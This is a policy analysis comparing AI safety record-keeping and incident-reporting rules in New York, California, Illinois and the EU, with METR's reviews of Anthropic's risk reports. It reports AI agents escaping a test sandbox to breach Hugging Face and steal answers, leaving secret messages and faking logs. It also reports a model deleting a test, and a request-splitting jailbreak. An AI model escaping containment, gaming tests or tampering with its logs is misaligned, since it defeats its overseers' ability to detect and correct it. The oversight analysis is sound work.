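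This requirement covers only the text that the developer blacks out. If the developer publishes the sentence "M completed 31 of 200 tasks" in full, it doesn't have to keep anything. If it writes three pages on how M broke into the practice network and blacks out two of them, it must keep those two. The transcripts were never part of the document, so the developer can delete them in either case. A developer can therefore reduce what it must keep by writing less. The amendment also doesn't specify when the five years begin. If they run from publication, the period for M would end in January 2032 even if M were still in use.

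The attorney general can seek fines if a large developer fails to publish or file a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Failing to keep redacted material is not on the list. A developer could expose itself to fines for losing its test records by promising in its framework to keep them, because breaking that promise would be a violation.

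| | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test records | Until five years after deployment ends | No duty | No duty |
| Other material to keep | Safety protocol and its revisions, for the same period | Redacted information, for five years | Redacted information, for five years |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | None | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets |
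| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the law firm O’Melveny gives the figure for its fines.

### The same clause in California

New York's drafters probably took the clause from California's Senate Bill 1047, which has almost the same wording. California's legislature passed that bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail to replicate them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was available, plus five years. It would also have required yearly outside audits and made developers keep the unredacted audit reports for the same period, according to LegiPlex, a legislative database.

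The public arguments were mostly about the bill as a whole rather than about keeping test results. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the bill addressed "hypothetical" concerns, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

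SB 53 was the compromise a year later. An earlier draft required annual independent audits from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), but legislators removed the requirement. Winshell attributes the law's weakening to technology industry lobbying (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 2025).

New York Governor Kathy Hochul presented the changes to the RAISE Act as a way to give the leading technology states a common benchmark. That is a good reason to use the same definitions and forms as California, but not to drop the requirement to keep test records. No California rule conflicts with keeping them, so a developer could have complied with both laws.

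Better objections to the clause are that "sufficient detail" is vague and that nobody can fully replicate a test of M without access to M. The records would also contain working attack methods, which the developer would have to guard for years. Lawyers suing the developer could demand the records, which might discourage it from running tests that could turn out badly. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, similarly warn that a company gains by doing fewer or weaker risk assessments if a duty applies only when it carries one out and the law sets no minimum for them.

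The 2025 text partly addressed that last objection by requiring a protocol that described the testing procedure in detail. SB 53 leaves much more to the developer. According to an analysis by California Assembly committee staff, the bill sets no particular standards for disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

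Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. According to Arnold and Llerena, the laws in California, New York and Illinois define these identically. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
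4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

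Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without harm, but the deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Two of M's records are examples of what this excludes. In the first, the contractor split up a request and so got M to explain how to disable an immobiliser. Nobody was harmed, so the incident isn't one of the first three kinds. It isn't the fourth kind either, because although the contractor deceived M, M did not deceive its developer.

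The answer would be the same if the contractor had asked about a nerve agent. The laws list expert help with a chemical weapon among the dangers, but discovering that M gives such help is not a critical safety incident until that help leads to harm. The discovery might appear in the summary of risk assessments that a large developer must publish with a new model, but the developer chooses how much detail to include.

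The second record is the engineer's note that M deleted a test while speeding up a program. This happened during ordinary work, so the exclusion for evaluations doesn't apply. Deleting a test that would have exposed a fault could count as deception, although M may have deleted it only because it was slow. It is also debatable whether a test of an ordinary program is one of the developer's "controls". But the incident doesn't meet the last condition, because one deleted test doesn't demonstrate a materially higher risk of mass death or a billion dollars in damage. The developer therefore doesn't have to report the note, and neither the California nor the New York law requires the developer to keep it.

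In a more serious case, suppose M deletes the log of its own actions during the 200 hacking tasks. The developer designed those tasks to elicit hacking, not the deletion of logs, so the incident might be reportable if it demonstrated enough risk. But if the developer had built a test specifically to see whether M would delete its logs, the deletion would fall under the exclusion for evaluations and would not be reportable, however alarming it was.

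This exclusion has a sensible purpose, since a developer that had to file an incident report whenever such a test succeeded would have a reason to run fewer of them. But it keeps the most systematic evidence of deception out of the incident reports, so the state learns of that evidence only through summaries the developer writes.

### The Hugging Face breach

A case in the summer of 2026 tested the definition. OpenAI was measuring how well the released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to an environment without internet access. Agents built on the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach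 on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

Arnold and Llerena assessed each condition. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen answers, or they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not an attack on an outside company, so the exclusion arguably did not cover the breach. The condition on catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the breach caused limited financial damage and no injuries.

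California reached the same result. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

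The faked logs make the case for deception much stronger than when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, but they don't settle the question of catastrophic risk. They also show that a model tampering with its own logs is a real danger.

The investigators could see only what OpenAI allowed. They examined activity from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected something irregular in May. They also agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded.

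New York's 2025 text would probably have covered the breach. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm. It had no exclusion for evaluations and didn't require deception. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that his bill would also have covered the breach. He was defending his own bill while running for Congress, but the failure of technical controls supports his claim. Even New York's broader definition would probably not have covered the engineer's note.

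Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting should not depend on facts that only an investigation can establish. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveal failures of safety and security. A wider definition would bring in more trivial reports, but they point out that current reports are so short that the added burden would be small. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. Their proposal is close to aviation's near-miss reporting and would suit anomaly reports better than the current laws do.

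### What the state receives and who can read it

An incident report must give the date, briefly describe the event, and state why it qualifies and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't have to include a transcript. In California, the developer must report within 15 days of discovering the incident. In New York, the deadline is 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. In both states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

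Large developers must also send the state a summary, though not the full text, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. These summaries matter because the most capable models are often unreleased, as one model involved in the Hugging Face breach was.

California and New York both exempt the incident reports and the summaries from their public records laws. The public will get an annual report of anonymised, aggregated incident information, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. A researcher could not use it to check one developer's system card against its filings. New York's office may share both the incident reports and the summaries with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows this for incident reports, but the same provision doesn't mention the summaries.

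California also protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The engineer who saw M delete a test might not qualify for these protections, and would struggle to argue that the deletion posed a substantial danger.

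### No duty to make records tamper-evident

Neither California's law nor New York's requires tamper-evident records. A developer doesn't have to hash its transcripts, get timestamps, log changes or give an outsider a copy. It could change M's score from 41 to 31, delete the original and publish the new score. That would violate the ban on misleading statements, but nothing in the laws would help anyone discover the change.

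These laws create some dated copies outside the developer's control. Once the state has received an incident report or a summary, the developer can file an amended version but can't quietly replace the original. If a summary from April gave M's score as 43 and the system card published in June gave it as 31, an official who compared the two could ask why. Anyone can also save a copy of a published safety framework, which developers must update with a justification within 30 days of a material change. These copies can reveal later changes to the developer's summaries, but not changes to the test results behind them.

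New York might be able to add requirements without a new law. The amended RAISE Act lets the office that administers it make rules and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could ask for a hash of the test archive with each summary, which would make later changes to the archive detectable. A rule to keep the archive itself would be harder to justify, because the legislature has just repealed that requirement.

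### How California's law is working

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step but says California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and enough information about serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports.

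Verification under SB 53 is weak so far. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports this argument, since it provides for no routine inspections or audits. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

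Outsiders have raised the known disputes. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 requires companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice, communicate honestly about it, and follow it. The group also argued that if OpenAI found its own rules unclear, it should have clarified them before the release. Such a dispute depends on the framework's wording on the release date, so even a dated copy of a voluntary plan is useful.

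In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face breach (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, and courts can penalise companies that destroy evidence once they expect to be sued. These obligations are much stronger than SB 53's requirements for test records, but they begin only after something has gone wrong, and they can't recover transcripts that the company had already routinely deleted.

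### Audits in Illinois and proposals in California

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its law provides for auditors to see unredacted material, for developers to keep the audit report, and for machine-readable summaries.

Access to unredacted material would let an auditor check M's published summary against the full version. But if the developer deleted the transcripts after writing up the test, the full version is only a longer summary. Keeping the audit report preserves the auditor's conclusion, but a later investigator would also want the auditor's working papers, which auditors of listed companies have to keep. Machine-readable summaries would make it easier to compare developers and notice when a figure changes from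 year to year.

Two California laws signed in September 2026 set up a system for approving independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. An audit by an approved organisation counts as relevant evidence if someone sues the developer. The state must publish the approval criteria by May 2027.

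In September, Newsom told officials to study whether verifiers should work inside the large developers' labs, whether they should check the developers' frameworks and risk assessments, and whether the definition of a critical safety incident should cover recent losses of control (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

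The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The list doesn't include a duty to keep test records, but independent testers would hold their own results, which the developer could not alter or leave out. The legislature would still have to enact the proposals.

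### Federal plans

Congress could override some of these state duties. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would override some state laws. According to the article, Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

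The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before they know what the standards require. The standards could include a rule on keeping test records, which would restore some of what New York repealed, but as a voluntary commitment.

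## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union has a rule similar to the one New York repealed, but in a voluntary code. Developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to document their safety tests, report the results to a regulator before or soon after a model's release, and keep the documentation for ten years. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025.

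### Legal standing and signatories

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them, document attempts to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The article says little about how to meet these requirements, but the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives the details.

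The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act and lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act. However, the safety chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

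The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027 (SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025)). The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

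The Commission can also fine a developer for a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Because the rule covers incomplete answers, it is useful against omission. For example, if the AI Office asks the developer of the invented model M how many times it ran its 200 hacking tasks, and the developer mentions only one of five runs, the Commission can fine it for that answer.

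### What goes into the Model Report

The main record under the Code is the Safety and Security Model Report, which the developer writes for the AI Office before it puts a model on the market. Under Measure 7.3, the report must include all evaluation results "relevant to understanding the systemic risks". For each evaluation, the developer must describe the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and what it did to draw out the model's full ability (elicitation). It must also compare scores across model versions and test settings.

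This would cover most of the settings that Reuel and colleagues found missing from published results. It also makes reporting only the best of several runs harder. If M scored 43, 37, 41, 45 and 44, all five scores belong in the report. But a developer might argue, as under New York's original clause, that the first four were only trial runs.

The chapter counts red-teaming as a form of evaluation. If a contractor got M to give expert help with a nerve agent, that finding would belong in the Model Report even though nobody was harmed. The US state laws would not treat it as an incident. The immobiliser trick would probably be left out, because car theft is not a systemic risk. The engineer's note about the deleted test did not come from an evaluation, so the developer can largely decide whether to include it.

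Measure 7.3 also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer must add any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and must supply a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples if the AI Office asks for them.

### What five samples can reveal

Suppose that 1% of the transcripts from an evaluation show a problem, such as M deleting the log of its own actions. A random transcript is free of the problem with probability 0.99, so the chance that five of them include at least one example is

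1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

For a 95% chance, the number of samples has to be at least

ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

which means 299. The same formulas give these figures for other rates:

| Share of transcripts with the problem | Chance that five samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

The table's figures hold for a large pool of transcripts. A single run of M's 200 tasks yields only 200 transcripts, and at a rate of 1%, two of them show the problem. The AI Office would need 155 of the 200 for a 95% chance of getting at least one that does.

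Five random transcripts have a 95% chance of including a problem only if it affects about 45% of transcripts or more. Such a small sample still has some value, because a few transcripts can reveal whether a test makes sense. Half the tasks in the customer-service benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues examined were flawed, so five random transcripts would have included at least one flawed task about 97% of the time, and a careful reader might have noticed the flaw.

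For rare behaviour, the AI Office depends on the developer's duty to supply important transcripts individually, and therefore on the developer's judgement of which ones are important. If the AI Office asked for 299 transcripts and M wrote 50,000 tokens on each task, it would receive about 11 million words. It would need software to search them, so it might as well ask for the whole set.

All of these calculations also assume that the sample is random, but the developer draws it. If M misbehaves in 20% of transcripts, a random set of five is clean about a third of the time. A developer that kept drawing until it got a clean set would need three attempts on average, and the result would look plausible to the AI Office. Larger samples make this only slightly harder. For a problem that affects 1% of transcripts, a clean set of 299 takes about 20 attempts, which a computer can make in seconds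 once somebody has marked the bad transcripts.

Measure 7.3 does not require the developer to prove how it chose the transcripts. The AI Office could verify the selection only if the developer had first committed to a numbered list of every transcript and someone else had then picked the numbers.

### Updates and access

Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update the Model Report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Possible reasons include a serious incident, a near miss, or a material change in what the model can do or tends to do. For its most capable models, the developer must send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. Every update must include a changelog with a version number, a date, and an explanation of what changed and why.

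The developer writes the changelog, so on its own it is no better than the edit history in a test log. Measure 7.7 adds an outside copy by requiring the developer to give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, and each update within five business days of approving it. The AI Office can then compare versions, as readers of a clinical trial registry can. The public cannot see the filings, and gets a summary only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

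The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. That exception may matter for American developers that test their models on classified subjects such as nuclear weapons.

A developer can also delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model, but this doesn't have to include the full evaluation results or any samples. M could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office saw a transcript.

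Outside evaluators can provide a partial check because the developer cannot edit their results. The developer must attach their available reports, as far as confidentiality allows. After release, it must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the chapter's rules, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

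### Incidents and near misses

The safety chapter gives a good reason to keep records before anything goes wrong. Information about what led up to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the developer learns of it. The cockpit recording from Alaska Airlines flight 1282 was similarly overwritten.

Measure 9.2 lists what the developer must record and report. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the available material on its role, and what the developer has done or recommends. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause, with the relevant inputs and outputs, and any connected patterns found after release, such as data on near misses. Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines for the first report:

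| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

Until the incident is resolved, the developer must update the report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. Under Measure 9.4, the developer must keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of the documentation or the incident, whichever is later.

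The Hugging Face breach, which fell short of California's threshold, appears to fall under the five-day deadline. The five days start when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. OpenAI detected something irregular in May but did not publicly connect its models with the breach until 21 July. To check whether OpenAI met the deadline, the AI Office would have to find out when staff first suspected the models, and dated anomaly reports would be the best evidence.

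OpenAI also filed an incident report about its agents' posts on the German wiki. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September, two days after the company's public admission. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, according to Cornelißen. Outsiders most need to know that date, because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks.

Near misses get less protection. The developer must report them to the AI Office under Measure 9.2 only if they seem connected to a serious incident. The engineer's note that M deleted a test has no such connection when the engineer writes it. The note would become relevant if M deleted something far more important a year later, but the five-year rule does not clearly cover it before then, and the developer might already have thrown it away.

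### Ten years of descriptions

Measure 10.1 requires the developer to keep a detailed description of the evaluations, "including their results and strategies", for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and to hand it over on request. New York's original clause would have required longer retention only for a model that stayed in use for more than five years.

However, a description with results need not include full transcripts, so the developer could arguably write a thorough account of M's test, send five samples to the AI Office and delete the other 195 transcripts. It could not then provide more samples later. The right to request them therefore implies that the developer should keep the transcripts, but Measure 7.3 doesn't specify for how long. A short addition to Measure 10.1 would fix this gap.

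The developer must also keep track of "key decisions" in its risk assessment, though it may wait until the AI Office asks before compiling them. An inspector would want to read about a decision like OpenAI's release of the GPT-4o update, preferably in notes from the time. But the ten-year rule covers the evaluation descriptions and similar documents, not these decisions.

None of these measures requires a hash or an outside timestamp. The AI Office's copies protect the Model Report but not the files the developer used to write it.

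### The logs in Articles 12 and 19

People discussing AI record-keeping often cite two other articles of the AI Act. Article 12 requires "high-risk" AI systems to record events automatically throughout their life, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Both articles are about systems in use, though they are sometimes mistaken for rules about safety tests.

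For example, a company might build a tool on M to rank job applicants. Recruitment software is generally high-risk, so the tool would have to log its operation, and an investigator could use the log to see how the tool treated an applicant. The log would not include M's 200 hacking tasks, which a different company ran before the tool existed. Article 55 applies to M itself, which is a general-purpose model.

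The logging duties are not yet in force. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

### What the AI Office has requested

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the safety questions concerned protection against model theft, outside evaluators' access, what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations,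 and monitoring after release. She did not mention transcripts or random samples. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By 6 December, it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

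The AI Office can examine models itself instead of relying on the developers' documents. A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how developers must give it access to a model and how it appoints independent experts (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. However, such tests cannot establish what happened in the developer's own runs.

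It is doubtful whether the AI Office has enough staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post and urged the office to use its powers more actively.

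Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Code does go beyond the text of Article 55, which does not mention random samples, changelogs or six-monthly updates. But developers may use other methods if they can show that those methods satisfy the act.

The more serious dispute is about tests of models that only the company can use. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers Constantin cites say this puts testing outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption is a weaker defence for the Hugging Face breach because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market.

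The exemption is unlikely to protect the test results of a released model, because Article 55 explicitly requires developers to evaluate such models, but it could well protect the records of a model that the developer never releases. Signatories of the Code also promise to assess risks during development, but that promise is voluntary and does not extend the Commission's legal powers.

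## METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, had been reading unpublished safety evidence for about a year when the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal questions in August 2026. METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own risks. On 20 October 2026, it published a review that agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate.

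### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models up to 15 July. One section deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model with aims of its own could cause a catastrophe while people rely on it for important work. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February. The section is mainly about two models, Claude Mythos 5 and one called only "Model 2".

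Anthropic builds its case from eight claims. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all its behaviour. For undetected misalignment limited to certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low.

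Anthropic also relies on its safeguards, which it thinks would be "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from a model with pervasive, undiscovered misalignment. The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that there is little risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model.

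### Why METR agreed and still objected

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version. These examples led the three METR researchers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the safeguards, even if every sentence in it was true.

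METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

These judgements are compatible, because a catastrophe requires a model that is both misaligned and able to cause one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model passes the alignment tests 95% of the time, and a misaligned one passes 80% of the time, perhaps because it recognises that it is in a test. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned becomes

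0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%

The tests have barely changed the estimate. But if a misaligned model of this ability has only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is about 0.09%. If a more capable successor passes the same tests but would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if misaligned, the overall risk is about 1.7%. All these numbers are invented. A finding of low risk that depends on limited ability therefore applies only to the models the reviewers considered, and the developer needs new evidence for the next one.

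The limits of a model's abilities are also hard to establish. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR could not use the results to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend, based partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. The 38 tasks measured programming and research skill, not the ability to act in secret.

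### Where METR relied on Anthropic's account

The METR researchers had only the report to work from, so they could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning followed from the facts it reported, but they could not check those facts.

| Anthropic's claim | Its evidence | What a reader of the report cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The models have weak covert abilities | Tests of ability | Whether Anthropic ran other tests or got other scores |
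| Severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with training and an assessment of the models' behaviour | Which transcripts staff read, and which examples they left out |
| Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe | Descriptions and tests of monitoring | Misbehaviour that the monitoring missed and nobody reported |
| Anthropic has considered the right threats | Its own list of threats | Which concerns staff raised and the report omits |

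An error disclosed in July shows why access to the underlying records matters. Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts.

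That search missed some relevant transcripts, which Anthropic's staff found in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this review found no further cases of similar severity. Anthropic found the error without METR having to read anything, because it had to assemble records for an outside reviewer and still had the January transcripts.

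Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and say that none affected their conclusions.

In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about models automating research. Anthropic planned revisions in response, and METR issued an updated review that took them into account. METR kept the original review public and added an appendix describing how the two reviews differ, so readers can see what METR thought before Anthropic responded.

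### Wider access from October

METR received less material for the October review, a single document, than for two earlier reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For a March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

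Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its findings. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their review under the earlier terms.

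On 5 November, METR published its first results obtained with greater access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on the private report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR had both versions of the risk report, so it could also compare their wording. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out most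 of the uncertainty. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public still can't check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted evidence. It used this right to publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

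Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR.

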